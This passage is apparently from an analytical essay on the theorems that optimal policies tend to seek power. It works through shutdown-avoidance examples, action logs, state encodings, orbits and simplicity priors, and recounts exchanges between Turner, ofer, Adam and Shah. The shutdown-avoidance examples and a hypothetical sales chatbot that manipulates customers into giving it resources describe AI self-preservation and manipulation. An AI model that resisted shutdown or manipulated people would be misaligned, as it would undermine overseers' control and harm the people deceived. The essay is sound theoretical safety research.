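                                     dead+aba or dead+abb
 start --b--> alive --two choices--> W+baa, X+bab,
                                     Y+bba or Z+bbb
```

Without the log, four of the five final states require survival, so surviving is optimal with probability 4/5 when rewards are IID and γ is near 1. With the log, each first action can lead to four final states. The four in which the agent is dead differ in what the log contains, and each gets its own reward. Surviving is then optimal with probability 4/8, or 1/2.

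A log can record an agent's actions even after the agent dies, because the agent formally still has actions in a terminal state. A log that stopped at death would leave the probability at 4/5, because the surviving agent's choices already led to different states. The student's blog would also stop at death. Dying is as good as surviving for a randomly chosen reward function only if the record continues after the agent has lost all influence over everything else.

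The log matters more when surviving leads to more choices. Suppose a survivor makes *n* further choices between two actions, and each sequence of choices leads to a different outcome. Without a log, the probability that survival is optimal is 2^*n*/(2^*n* + 1), which is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, for *n* = 10. Adding a log that continues after death lowers the probability to exactly 1/2 for every *n*, which removes the tendency to avoid death, because the dead branch then has as many final states as the surviving branch.

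### Why POWER is equal at each depth

In the logged world, the part of the diagram below "dead" has the same shape as the part below "alive". From either state, the agent makes two choices and then stays where it is. Under IID rewards, both halves of the tree have the same reward distribution, so the best policy has the same average value in each. This holds at every discount rate because the timing of the choices also matches.

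The same reasoning applies to any two states that the agent reaches after the same number of actions. It does not apply to states at different depths, because an agent further down the tree has fewer choices left. With uniform rewards, the long-run POWER of each state is as follows.

| Actions taken so far | Alive | Dead, without a log | Dead, with a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
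| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding the log raises the POWER of having just died from 1/2 to 4/5, the same as for having just survived. ofer first claimed, correctly, that POWER is equal across states reachable "in a given time step", but the later blog comment and ofer's closing summary extended this to all states. That would be true of an infinite tree, where every state has an identical tree below it, but not of the finite tree ofer proposed in reply to Turner.

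The slip doesn't weaken ofer's argument, because POWER-seeking compares actions at the same state, and these always lead to states at the same depth. In the logged world every such comparison is a tie, so no action is strictly more POWER-seeking than its alternative.

### What happens to the orbits

Turner first replied to the blog example that ofer was still considering only IID rewards. The newer theorems, which he had not yet published, cover every reward distribution by counting the members of its orbit. However, the permutations act on the listed states, so changing the list also changes the orbit.

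In the original seven-state world, an average-optimal agent goes right for 3,780 of the 5,040 rearrangements of seven different rewards. Splitting state 3 into three states that the agent can choose between gives nine states, and going right is best for exactly half of the 362,880 rearrangements of nine different rewards. In the small world with death and survival, survival is best for 4/5 of the rearrangements of nine different rewards. Adding the log brings the number of states to 15, and survival is best for half of the roughly 1.3 trillion rearrangements. The conditions of the theorem then hold in both directions, so the two sides must tie in every orbit.

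Even a goal that gives the new states equal rewards has a different orbit after the redescription. The earlier rewards for states 1 to 7 were 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. Giving all three shutdown states the 0.6 that belonged to state 3 describes the same goal in more detail, and going right is still best because state 6 offers 0.9. Because 0.6 now appears three times, the orbit has 60,480 members. Going right and going down are each strictly best for 23,760 of them, and the remaining 12,960 are ties.

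The permutations can separate the three copies of 0.6. In three quarters of the members, some shutdown states have a reward of 0.6 and others have a different reward, even though the original goal rewarded all three equally. Only 720 of the 60,480 members still reward them equally.

Carrying over all 5,040 of the original rearrangements in the same way gives reward functions in seven different orbits, one for each of the seven numbers that can appear three times. Going right is still best for 3,780 of these reward functions. But the 5,040 make up only one in 84 of the reward functions in those seven orbits, and counting the rest makes the overall split even. The tendency to go right therefore disappears because the larger orbits contain many goals that the original model could not represent.

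Later work makes the size of the tendency depend even more directly on the number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result of Turner and colleagues for the world with two rooms and a shutdown state. It guarantees that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, where the earlier theorem guaranteed at least half. This answers the question Turner and colleagues left open about worlds with several matching swaps. The paper adds that in Pac-Man, dying immediately is average-optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

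The shares can be just as lopsided in favour of shutdown. If the seven-state world has a million shutdown states that the agent can choose between, shutdown is the best outcome under all but about three in a million rearrangements of distinct rewards. Thorstad makes a similar point with a variant he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states.

Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that their "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some members may be more likely than others to be the goal someone specifies. After a split, all the goals that rank one way of being switched off above another get equal weight too. A designer who doesn't care about the position of the machine's arm at shutdown would have little reason to specify any of these goals.

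## The reply that the agent's interface fixes the model

Turner accepts that an agent with a million shutdown states to choose from would tend to shut down, but he denies that a modeller can simply declare that an agent has them. He argues this in *MDPs are not subjective*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2021 as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, and defends it in a long exchange in the comments.

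### From encodings to a model

Turner starts with how engineers train an agent. They train a policy function, a program that takes in an observation and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. They first have to decide what the observations are, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens. They also have to decide what the outputs are, such as numbers from 1 to 10 that go to a robot's motors or to the computer running the game. Turner calls these the state encoding and the action encoding. Together they form an interface between the agent and the rest of the world.

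Once the agent's interface is fixed, the world determines what the agent sees when it acts. If the observations are Markovian, they can serve as the states of an MDP, and the world's dynamics give the transition probabilities. The modeller then has nothing left to choose, because the interface and the dynamics determine exactly one rewardless MDP.

In Turner's Pac-Man example, the player stands next to a red ghost. Moving left ends the game on one terminal screen, and moving right continues it. A critic could say that this screen is secretly "5 googolplex different terminal states". Turner replies that this is a claim about the encoding, so anyone can check it, and that it is false. The critic's claim also implies that someone could in theory write reward functions that distinguish all these versions of the screen. Turner concedes that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to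 make the player die immediately.

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, so an input with that many possible values would need more than 10^100 bits. No machine could have such an encoding, because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But ofer's objection needs far fewer states. Turner and colleagues count thousands of long-run outcomes for a player who avoids the ghost, and 13 extra bits under the dead player's control would give 8,192 final screens.

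Even a split of that size might change little. Suppose the game lets a player who dies enter three letters, which appear on the final screen beside the final positions of the player and the ghosts. Dying now then gives a choice of 17,576 final screens. But a player who survives now and dies later gets the same choice for each of the many final positions still open. Dying at once is therefore still the best move for only a small share of reward functions. To reverse the result, an encoding would have to add detail to this death but not to later ones.

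Pac-Man is also a convenient example because the program that plays the game keeps running when the character dies, and receives the game-over screen. When someone switches off a robot together with its computer, the policy function receives no input, so the state encoding doesn't determine how many shutdown states there are. Someone has to stipulate the number, for example in training code that treats every way of being switched off as the same end of the episode. In the comments, ofer asked what the transition function looks like while the computer that runs the agent is down, and Turner agreed that this complicates things.

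### When the current observation is not enough

Turner's argument fails if the next observation depends on more than the current one and the latest action. This may happen in Pac-Man if each observation is a single screen. After the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts are harmless for a few seconds, and a still image doesn't show exactly how much of that time is left. The next screen then depends partly on earlier ones.

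Engineers often solve this kind of problem by giving the policy function several recent screens. This doesn't create extra game-over states for long, because after a few steps all the screens in the input show the same final picture. A more general solution is to use the whole history of observations and actions as the state, which makes any environment Markovian. But this is the unrolling from ofer's blog example, and it removes the tendency to survive if the history includes joystick moves after death. Both solutions give the agent what it needs to play the same game, but the theorems have different consequences for each.

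Turner adds in a parenthesis that he thinks his point also holds for partially observable models (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only part of the state. But the interface fixes less in these models. A reinforcement learning lecture from McGill University (2024) describes a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each possible future sequence. The agent's interface and the world's dynamics determine this matrix, but different sets of hidden states can produce the same one. Suppose a coin lies under a table and no observation will ever reveal which side is up. If a modeller chooses to include the coin, the number of hidden states doubles, but the predictions about the agent's observations stay the same.

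This matters outside games because the real world is not fully observable, as Turner and Prasad Tadepalli acknowledge in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

### Adam's three-state Pac-Man

One commenter, whom Turner calls only Adam, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. He may be Adam Shimi, whom Turner and colleagues thank in their paper, although they also thank an Adam Gleave. Adam granted that the real world largely determines the MDP once someone has chosen an interface, but he thought the subjectivity then lies in the choice of interface.

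He proposed a version of Pac-Man with only three states, which he called "red-ghost", "starting-state" and "live-happily-ever-after".

```
 (red-ghost) <--left-- [starting-state] --right--> (live-happily-ever-after)
```

Each move now leads to only one terminal state. With uniform IID rewards, each of these states has a POWER of 1/2, and each move is optimal with probability 1/2 at every discount rate. If the three states have different rewards, moving right is best under three of the six ways to arrange those rewards among the states, and moving left is best under the other three. Neither move keeps more options open, so optimal policies no longer tend to avoid the ghost.

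Whether this model fits an agent depends on what the agent can do. If the agent controls the joystick but can only tell these three situations apart, it can't see the ghosts coming once it has moved right. It will sometimes die, depending on positions that its input doesn't contain, so the model fails Turner's condition. The model does fit an agent whose "right" action hands the game over to another program that never loses. We can use Turner's test to determine which of these agents the three-state model fits, but engineers could build either one.

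Adam thought some encodings were better than others. He described a trade-off in which using fewer states and actions makes a model simpler and more usable, while using more improves performance. His three-state game is too simple to perform well, and ofer's blog example is too complicated. He doubted that there is one true encoding, but expected the models near an acceptable compromise to be similar enough to leave the power-seeking result unchanged.

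This is a sensible description of what engineers do, but it doesn't give an independent standard for choosing the states, because "good performance" means good performance at some task, and the task determines which details are worth keeping. For example, a model of a student can leave out the student's blog if the goal is to pass exams, but not if the goal is to write a good blog.

Adam also worried about how anyone would check a claim such as the one about 5 googolplex states. If one had to find optimal policies and watch whether they sought power, the check could be dangerous, and the theory would not help anyone avoid such agents. Turner answered that nobody has to run anything, because the dynamics and the two encodings determine the model. He is right, at least when the designers know what they have built. He added that one could also treat an agent's power-seeking tendencies as evidence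 about its encoding.

### Turner's four-step procedure

After continuing the discussion with Adam in private, Turner wrote that he was not claiming that only one architecture is correct. He proposed the following steps for predicting whether the agents we build will have optimal policies that seek power.

1. Consider the underlying environment, which he assumes is Markovian.
2. Consider the different state and action encodings that we might give the agent.
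3. For each encoding, fix a reward distribution that reflects the goals we expect to assign.
4. See what the theory predicts.

Suppose a forecaster applies this to the seven-state world. She thinks there is a 70% chance that engineers will use a single code for shutdown and a 30% chance that they will distinguish three positions of the machine's arm that the agent can choose between. If she assumes IID rewards in both cases, going right is optimal with probability 3/4 under the first encoding and 1/2 under the second. Her overall probability that going right is optimal is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.675.

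The procedure limits the influence of strange encodings. If the forecaster also gives a 1% chance to an encoding with a million shutdown states, and scales down the other two chances to make room, her forecast falls by less than 0.01. Anyone who wants to give that encoding more weight has to argue that engineers are likely to use it.

Turner says that once we account for the dynamics and for our beliefs about architectures and rewards, the prediction "has no subjective degrees of freedom". But the prediction depends heavily on those beliefs. A second forecaster who swaps the 70% and the 30% gets 0.575, and neither forecaster has misapplied the theorems. The third step also involves a substantial hidden assumption in this example, because using IID rewards under the second encoding assumes that goals are likely to concern the arm's position.

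Turner finds it plausible that the choice of encoding won't affect the prediction much in practice, but says he is not yet claiming this. Adam expects something similar of reasonable models, and neither gives a proof or a test. The earlier splitting examples make the claim plausible for Pac-Man but doubtful for worlds as small as the seven-state one.

### What "subjective" can mean

Turner and Adam agree on more than their exchange suggests, because they use "subjective" in different senses. Calling the model subjective can mean that it is arbitrary, with nothing about the agent making one list of states better than another. It can also mean that one list is right for the agent but we are uncertain which. Or it can mean that the list depends on the agent's design, so two agents in the same physical world have different lists if engineers gave them different inputs.

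Turner's reply addresses the charge that the choice of model is arbitrary, and it succeeds for a finished agent whose inputs and outputs satisfy his condition. Two people who disagree about whether such an agent has one game-over state or three can check the encoding. Turner accepts that we may be uncertain about the encodings. He also accepts that the result is relative to a design, since he tells Adam that the encoding "doesn't have to be unique". Adam's objection is about this relativity, so Turner's reply does not answer it.

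In the thread on Carlsmith's report, Turner says that there is "some dependence on modelling choices". The same distinction makes this consistent with the claim that the model is not subjective, if the "choices" are guesses about which encoding an agent has or will have. People who guess differently get different answers, but each guess can turn out to be true or false.

Philosophical work on agency shows how easily relativity is confused with arbitrariness. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, which they describe as a collection of arbitrary commitments, including a boundary between the agent and what is outside it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects in a footnote that this view makes agency a property of perspective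 rather than of the system. Turner can avoid a similar objection to the extent that the encodings are physical facts about the machine, which any observer would find.

However, even when a machine is finished, there can be some choice about where to draw the line between agent and environment. In a reinforcement learning course at the University of Alberta, Machado's answer is "It depends!", and he adds that the line is often closer than people think.

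For instance, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an encoder that compresses images before they reach the policy. One can treat the images as the states and the encoder as part of the agent, or treat the encoder's outputs as the states. Suppose the images show three possible arm positions after shutdown, the agent can choose among them, and the encoder gives the same output for all three. Then going right in the seven-state world is optimal with probability 1/2 if the images are the states, and 3/4 if the encoder's outputs are. The machine and its wiring are the same in both cases. To choose between the descriptions, one has to know whether the reward depends on the images or only on the encoder's outputs.

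### Is there a correct level of detail?

Changing only the labels in a model clearly makes no difference. Two rewardless MDPs differ only in their labels, and are called isomorphic, if their states and actions can be paired one to one so that all the transition probabilities match. Turner points out in the comments that optimal policies have the same tendencies in isomorphic models, and the definitions of POWER and of orbits support this. Splitting a state changes the number of states, so the old and new models are not isomorphic, and we can't use Turner's point to choose between them.

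State abstraction means merging states that a more detailed description keeps apart. Merging states can produce a model that is no longer Markovian. Allen and colleagues give an example with four states and two actions, in which they merge two of the states into a group B. If the agent has been acting at random, taking the first action in B leads to another group, A, with probability 1/2. But if the agent has just come from A by taking the second action, the first action takes it back to A with certainty. Since the agent can repeat the second action in B any number of times, no fixed amount of memory is enough to make the merged model Markovian.

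The Markov condition therefore rules out some models as too coarse. It also connects naturally to ofer's tree, since the McGill University lecture starts from the tree of everything that can happen and describes states as classes of equivalent trajectories through it. If every node were completely different from the others, there would be nothing interesting to learn. This gives engineers a good reason to avoid ofer's log, but the theorems concern policies that are already optimal, so no learning is needed.

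Many merges pass the Markov test and still change the result. If a modeller merges states 6 and 7 of the seven-state world, both actions in state 5 lead to the merged state, and every other transition is unchanged. The new model predicts the agent's movements between the remaining states perfectly, but it cannot represent the earlier reward function, which gave 0.9 to state 6 and 0.5 to state 7.

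The next table shows the effect of merging more states. The probabilities are based on IID rewards for the remaining states and on long-run average reward alone.

| States merged into one | Reward functions that the model can no longer represent | Probability that going right is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3/4 |
| 6 and 7 | Those with different rewards for 6 and 7 | 2/3 |
| 4, 6 and 7 | Those with different rewards for different ways of finishing the job | 1/2 |
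| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | Those with different rewards for different final states | All policies tie |
| All seven | All except constant functions | All policies tie |

Every model in the table is Markovian. In the last one, a single state leads to itself whatever the agent does, which is a correct but useless description of any world. Allen and colleagues warn that learned representations can collapse in this way. An encoder trained only to make the next compressed state predictable from the current one may learn to map every input to zero. A modeller therefore can't use transition probabilities alone to decide where to stop merging states.

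Bisimulation adds the missing constraint by taking rewards into account. For a single reward function, two states are bisimilar if they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of moving into each group of bisimilar states. One can extend this to a whole set of reward functions by allowing a merge of states *s* and *t* only under these conditions:

```
R(s) = R(t)                    for every reward function R in the set
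P(group | s, a) = P(group | t, a)   for every action a and every merged group
```

In a finite MDP, each set of reward functions has exactly one coarsest merge that satisfies both conditions, and in this sense there is a correct level of detail. If no reward function in the set depends on the position of the machine's arm, the three shutdown states merge into one. Otherwise, those that get different rewards under some function in the set must stay separate.

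However, the procedure needs the set of reward functions as an input. If a modeller admits every possible reward function over the listed states, then for any two states, some function gives them different rewards, so the first condition forbids all merging. This is equally true of the seven-state world, the version with a million shutdown states and the world with a log of past actions, so each list passes as having exactly the right amount of detail. The modeller can find that one of them has too much detail only after deciding which differences can matter to the reward.

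Turner accepts in the comments that the state and action representations determine which reward functions we can express, and writes that the theory should reflect this. If the reward depends only on the agent's encoded input, the encoding limits which differences can matter, but that doesn't mean any plausible goal depends on all the differences it encodes. Turner explicitly considers only which reward functions people could specify in theory, not which they could express in practice.

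### Goals about things the agent cannot see

The reply also assumes that the reward depends only on the input. A commenter who later deleted their comments suspected that the theory would run into problems whenever the reward reaches the agent independently of its sensors, and thought this would be the main case in practice. Turner asked for a concrete example, but the exchange ended without one he accepted.

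Suppose, for example, that the machine in the seven-state world delivers parcels and can switch itself off at any of three addresses, leaving a parcel at the one it chooses. Its input contains the same "off" code in each case. Turner's method therefore gives the machine one shutdown state, and going right is optimal with probability 3/4 under IID rewards. But the owner sets the reward after hearing from the customers, and cares which address received the parcel. A model that can represent the owner's goals needs three shutdown states, which lowers the probability to 1/2.

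Now suppose that the owner doesn't care which of the three ways the machine uses to finish the job, even though its sensors distinguish them. States 4, 6 and 7 then merge into one, which leaves one final state on the right and three ways of shutting down. The probability of going right falls to 1/4. The machine has had the same sensors, actions and surroundings throughout, so its interface can't explain why the three answers differ.

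*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post, treats the states of the environment, the agent's observations and the agent's internal states as separate sets. In the delivery machine's case, the parcel's address is part of the environment, while the "off" code is an observation. Turner's argument treats the environment's states and the observations as the same set, which is harmless in a fully observable game where the reward depends on the screen, but the two sets differ for the delivery machine.

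Turner could respond by adding the address to the state. This gives the right model for the owner's goals, but he would be adding the address because the reward depends on it, not because the agent senses it. He could instead restrict the theory to goals about the agent's own inputs, as he does in a dispute with ofer over a sales chatbot. The theorems would then not apply to a machine whose owner pays for parcels at particular addresses.

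His earlier suggestion of describing the world through a planning agent's learned concepts is another possible solution. An agent with a concept of addresses could have goals about them even if its current input doesn't show them. But two agents with identical interfaces can learn different concepts, so the list of states would again depend on something other than the interface. Turner says in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that by "model" he doesn't mean an agent's internal picture of the world. The post therefore doesn't determine how many shutdown states the delivery machine has. That depends on which differences between the addresses its goals can take into account.

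## Why the choice of states and the choice of reward distribution belong together

In the examples so far, splitting a state or adding an action log lengthens the list of states and also changes the distribution over goals, because each new state gets its own independent reward. Turner separated the two changes in a comment to ofer. He took a distribution over goals for a world without an action log, translated it to the same world with a log, and concluded that optimal agents would avoid shutdown just as often as before.

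### Translating goals into a more detailed model

Suppose each state s' of a detailed model corresponds to one state f(s') of the original model. For example, if the added detail is an action log, f deletes the log. The first equation below turns a reward function R for the original model into a reward function R' for the detailed one. The second equation follows from the first.

```
R'(s')    = R(f(s'))
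Q'(s', a) = Q(f(s'), a)
```

Q(s, a) is the highest discounted total reward an agent can earn from state s if its first action is *a*. The second equation also requires f to preserve transition probabilities. If an action leads from f(s') to a state *t* with some probability in the original model, it must lead from s' to the detailed versions of *t* with the same total probability. A log meets this condition because it only records what the agent does.

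The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With none left, the agent gets only the reward of its current state, which is the same in both models. If the most reward the agent can expect with *n* steps left is the same in both models, it is also the same with *n* + 1, because the current reward is the same and each action leads to equally good futures with the same probabilities. Taking the limit as *n* grows extends the result to an endless run. An agent with a log has more policies, since it can act differently after different logs, but none of them gets more reward than the best policy that ignores the log.

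The same actions are therefore optimal in both models for every reward function R, so any distribution over R gives the same optimality probabilities and POWER with or without the log.

In the small world with death and survival, f maps seven of the 15 logged states to "dead" and the other eight one to one to the remaining original states. The four final states in which the agent is dead therefore share one reward. An agent that dies gets that single draw whatever its log contains, while a survivor can pick the best of four draws. Survival is optimal with probability 4/5, the same as without the log. If each of the 15 states had its own IID reward, that probability would be 1/2, and the long-run POWER of having just died would rise to 4/5 instead of staying at 1/2.

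### What "IID over states" assumes about goals

Under the translated distribution, the reward of each logged state is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the rewards are no longer independent, because the seven dead states always have the same reward.

The translated distribution is certain to produce a goal that treats all seven dead states alike. Such a goal has probability zero if the rewards are drawn afresh from a continuous distribution. Assuming IID rewards over the 15 states therefore rules out, with probability 1, every goal that the original model could represent.

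Turner also notes that the uniform IID distribution has maximum entropy in the original model, meaning that it reflects the fewest assumptions about rewards, but that its translation into the logged model is far from maximum entropy because it requires that rewards not depend on the log. The beliefs about goals that count as making the fewest assumptions therefore depend on which states the model includes.

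Goals can also depend slightly on the log, which barely weakens the tendency for survival to be optimal. Suppose a state's reward is the sum of a part that depends on the world and *w* times a part that depends on the log. Each part is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each world state and each log. For a far-sighted agent, the probability that survival is optimal is 0.80 if *w* = 0, 0.77 if *w* = 0.1 and 0.61 if *w* = 1, and it approaches 0.50 as *w* grows.

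Changing the reward distribution can also have the same effect as splitting a state. In the seven-state world, the modeller could keep a single shutdown state but give its reward the distribution of the highest of *k* uniform draws, so that the chance of a reward below *x* is *x*^*k*. If the other states keep their uniform rewards, going right is optimal in the long run with probability 3/(3 + *k*), the same as with *k* shutdown states and IID rewards. A critic who claims that shutdown is really a million states therefore makes the same prediction about which way the agent goes as one who claims that typical goals value shutdown as highly as the best of a million draws.

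### Two readings of the same calculation

ofer and Turner agree on this mathematics. In the TurnTrout thread, ofer's conclusion was that POWER needs a well-chosen reward distribution. In the later exchange ofer suggested how to choose it: weight each reward function by the probability that we will encounter an AI that pursues it. If we start from beliefs about such goals, we can translate them into any model detailed enough to express them, and the choice among those models stops mattering.

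ofer also thought it absurd that an action log could make the instrumental convergence thesis inapplicable. The log influences nothing else, and one can add it to any environment, however large. On ofer's reading, the failure of the IID calculation after such a trivial addition shows that the IID distribution was the wrong one for the purpose.

Turner reads the calculation as correct, but for a different question. Most goals defined over logged states do favour no particular action, because a richer state allows more goals. In the TurnTrout thread, he said that POWER accepts any bounded reward distribution, and that one shouldn't need "to contort the distribution" to get reasonable results. However, he granted to ofer that the logged world has no instrumental convergence unless one restricts the reward functions. So for the kind of log ofer had in mind, getting a reasonable result does require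 a special distribution.

The same difference explains their dispute about a sales chatbot. ofer described a chatbot whose state contains all the text so far, so different sequences of messages always lead to different states. Both accepted that POWER with IID rewards is then equal across states. ofer still expected an optimal chatbot to seek power if its reward were the money the customer pays, because some message might manipulate the customer into giving it control over resources. Turner answered that this describes the incentives under one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns the incentives under most reward functions. ofer replied that counting all reward functions equally would be relevant only if someone drew the AI's reward function uniformly at random.

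ofer's reading fits better with the practical use of the theorems, which is to predict what agents with realistic goals will do. Turner's own four-step procedure also asks for a reward distribution that reflects the goals we expect to assign. His reading does keep apart two claims that are easy to confuse, since a model in which most goals seek power says little about an agent whose goal is known.

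The paper supports both readings. Turner and colleagues write that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution" and illustrate this with goals that reward a single state. In the seven-state world, a goal that gives 1 to state 3 and 0 to every other state gives shutdown a POWER of 1 and state 2 a POWER of 0. In their discussion, they say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when their conditions hold. But "arbitrary" has no fixed meaning until someone has listed the states, and after the log is added to the small world, survival has no advantage under the same lack of information.

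### Goals about whole histories

An action log removes instrumental convergence because it lets a reward function reward any sequence of actions directly. In the logged world with eight final states, a goal can reward only the log *aab*. There is one such goal for each of the eight sequences, and four of them require the agent to die on its first move. Without the log, there are only five goals that reward a single final state, and only one of them favours dying.

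Rohin Shah had used the same freedom to make a point about rational agents in general. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over histories and actions as follows:

```
U(h, a) = 1   if the policy takes action a after history h
U(h, a) = 0   otherwise
```

An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, and no other behaviour earns more. The construction also works for a robot that twitches constantly and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise some utility function, though neither seems to be trying to achieve anything.

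The construction can fail when the policy calls for shutdown. Suppose the policy shuts the machine down on its first move and rewards then stop. An agent that follows the policy gets a total reward of 1. An agent that disobeys once loses that reward but stays on, and can then get 1 at every later step by doing what the policy prescribes for its new history. Even a reward function meant to encourage shutdown can therefore give more reward for avoiding it. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction proposed giving no reward after the first deviation, which fixes this. Shah replied that he had assumed the run never ends.

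Coherence arguments show that an agent whose choices violate certain consistency conditions does worse by its own standards, and that an agent whose choices satisfy them acts as if it maximised expected utility. Shah argued that this alone doesn't show that an intelligent agent must be goal-directed, because every policy maximises some utility function over histories. Grace (2021) disputes this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

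The part of Shah's argument that matters for the power-seeking theorems is his reply to readers who wanted to restrict utility functions to states of the world. He accepted that there may be good reasons to expect such goals, such as people wanting agents that bring about particular outcomes. But these reasons are facts about how people build agents, and they don't follow from the mathematics of expected utility. Similarly, a modeller may have good reasons to leave the log out of the state, but those don't follow from the mathematics either.

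In August 2021, Turner compared how strong instrumental convergence is for goals defined over different objects. In his example, an agent sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and its later actions no longer change the image, but if it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control.

For an image with four pixels, the table below gives the probability that the best result after flipping pixel 2 first beats the best result after flipping pixel 1 first. Each thing the goal can distinguish gets an independent random value.

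| What the goal assigns values to | Options after pixel 1, three steps | Options after pixel 2, three steps | Probability for pixel 2, three steps | Probability for pixel 2, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of actions and images | 16 | 16 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Sequences of images | 1 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.999996 |
| The final image, marked alive or dead | 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.889 |

The first row matches the logged world because a dead agent can still produce 16 different action sequences. In the second row, those sequences no longer matter because a dead agent sees the same thing after all of them. A survivor can produce a different sequence of images with each choice of actions, so its advantage grows exponentially with the number of steps. The last row corresponds to average reward in an MDP, where only the final image counts. A survivor can reach at most eight final images however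 many steps it takes, so its advantage soon levels off.

Turner concluded that instrumental convergence depends on the structure of goals as well as the structure of the environment. He also observed that the theorems don't require an MDP and apply whenever an agent maximises expected utility over a finite list of outcomes, or over lotteries between them. This extends the theorems to agents that see only part of the world. But someone still has to decide which outcomes to list separately, and the table shows how much depends on that decision.

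### Why orbits don't remove the choice

The orbit theorems hold for every starting distribution, including the translated one. But "most" refers to all rearrangements of rewards among the listed states, and these can make rewards depend on the log even if they didn't before.

In the logged world, the translated distribution gives seven particular states the same reward. Its orbit has 6,435 members, one for each choice of seven states out of 15. Under the average-reward criterion, survival is more likely than dying to be optimal for 2,335 of these distributions, less likely for another 2,335, and equally likely for the remaining 1,765.

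The translated distribution is one of the 2,335 that favour survival. In most of the others, the seven states that share a reward have nothing natural in common. One, for example, might give the same reward to being alive after the first action, to the outcome W, and to being dead with five particular logs. Giving it the same weight as the distribution that ignores the log is an assumption about which goals are relevant.

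A modeller could allow only those rearrangements that keep the seven dead states together, by permuting the original nine states first and translating afterwards. This restores the result from the original world. But the modeller must then stipulate in advance that the log doesn't matter, so the orbit no longer determines the goals.

### Simplicity priors

ofer proposed another way of choosing a distribution, which was to give more probability to simpler goals. A simplicity prior usually gives a reward function R a weight of 2^(−K(R)). K(R) is the Kolmogorov complexity of R, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Turner accepted that one can use such a distribution in the definition of POWER.

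At first sight, this favours goals that ignore the log. If each reward takes 8 bits, a table with one reward for each of the nine original states takes 72 bits, while a table for the 15 logged states takes 120. The gap grows quickly as logs get longer, because *n* choices between two actions produce 2^*n* possible logs, and the table for an arbitrary goal must have a separate entry for each.

But there are also many more long tables than short ones. There are 2^120 tables of 120 bits, each with a weight proportional to 2^(−120), so these two factors cancel. The total weight of all goals of one kind then depends on the length of the instruction for reading the table, which would be either "use a separate entry for each logged state" or "delete the log, then look up what remains".

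A toy prior might contain only these two kinds of goals, with uniformly random entries. If the instruction to delete the log is 3 bits shorter than the alternative, goals that don't depend on the log have eight times as much weight as the other kind, and survival is optimal with probability 0.77. If it is 3 bits longer, the weights are reversed and the probability is 0.53.

Which instruction is shorter depends on the language. If the language stores the world and the log as separate variables, a program can ignore the log by never reading that variable. If the language only numbers the 15 logged states in an arbitrary order, the program has to list the seven that count as dead. This takes about 13 bits, and listing almost any other seven states would take as many. The advantage of survival then largely disappears, for the same reason as in the orbit.

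The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits this dependence. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that for every object *x*:

```
| K_A(x) − K_B(x) | ≤ c
```

A program in one language can run in the other through an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on the program, so the weight of any goal can differ between the languages by a factor of at most 2^*c*.

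However, the theorem puts no limit on the size of *c*. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, the weight of a goal can change by a factor of about 10^30. In the toy prior, a change of a few bits turned a strong tendency into a weak one. Two languages are guaranteed to agree on which of two goals is simpler only if the goals' description lengths in one language differ by more than 2*c*. For any goal, however strange, some universal language expresses it in a single short symbol.

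In prediction problems, a large constant often does little lasting harm because enough data eventually outweighs the prior. But someone who uses the theorems to reason about agents that don't exist yet can't observe those agents' goals, so there may be no data to outweigh the prior.

One could still hope that the orbit theorems carry over to simplicity priors, and Shah sketched an argument for this in the comments on Turner's pixel example. For each goal that doesn't favour power-seeking, suppose that *N* permutations turn it into one that does. A program can describe each of these partners by computing the original goal and then applying the right permutation. In the corrected version of the sketch, naming the permutation takes about log₂ *N* bits, and a further *c* bits go to the code that finds suitable permutations. The partners' combined weight, relative to the original goal, is then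 at least about:

```
N × 2^(−log₂ N − c) = 2^(−c)
```

The number of partners cancels out. Another commenter pointed out that *c* is also large, because the code has to describe the whole environment and check each permutation against the theorem's conditions. Even for a very simple MDP this would take well over 100 bits, so the weight the argument guarantees to the power-seeking partners is less than 2^(−100) times that of the original goal. Their actual weight could be much higher, but the sketch gives no reason to think so. Shah retracted the claim.

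### Are simple goals about the log common?

Turner and ofer disagreed about what a simplicity prior would do in practice. ofer argued that very few of the reward functions that depend on the action history have a short description. ofer also argued that the log is just another small part of the environment, like a recording from a security camera in the same room, and that adding such an object shouldn't much change the goals an AI is likely to have.

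Turner replied that there are many simple ways to write a goal that uses the log, such as "start with *aab*" or the same goal for any other short sequence. He challenged ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man, using only the state of the game, under which a far-sighted optimal player begins by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist, but Turner thought they were hard to specify, whereas with a log one can simply reward the required moves. In his view, the log matters because the state divides neatly into a world and a record of actions, and the record continues even after the agent has died, not because of the log's size.

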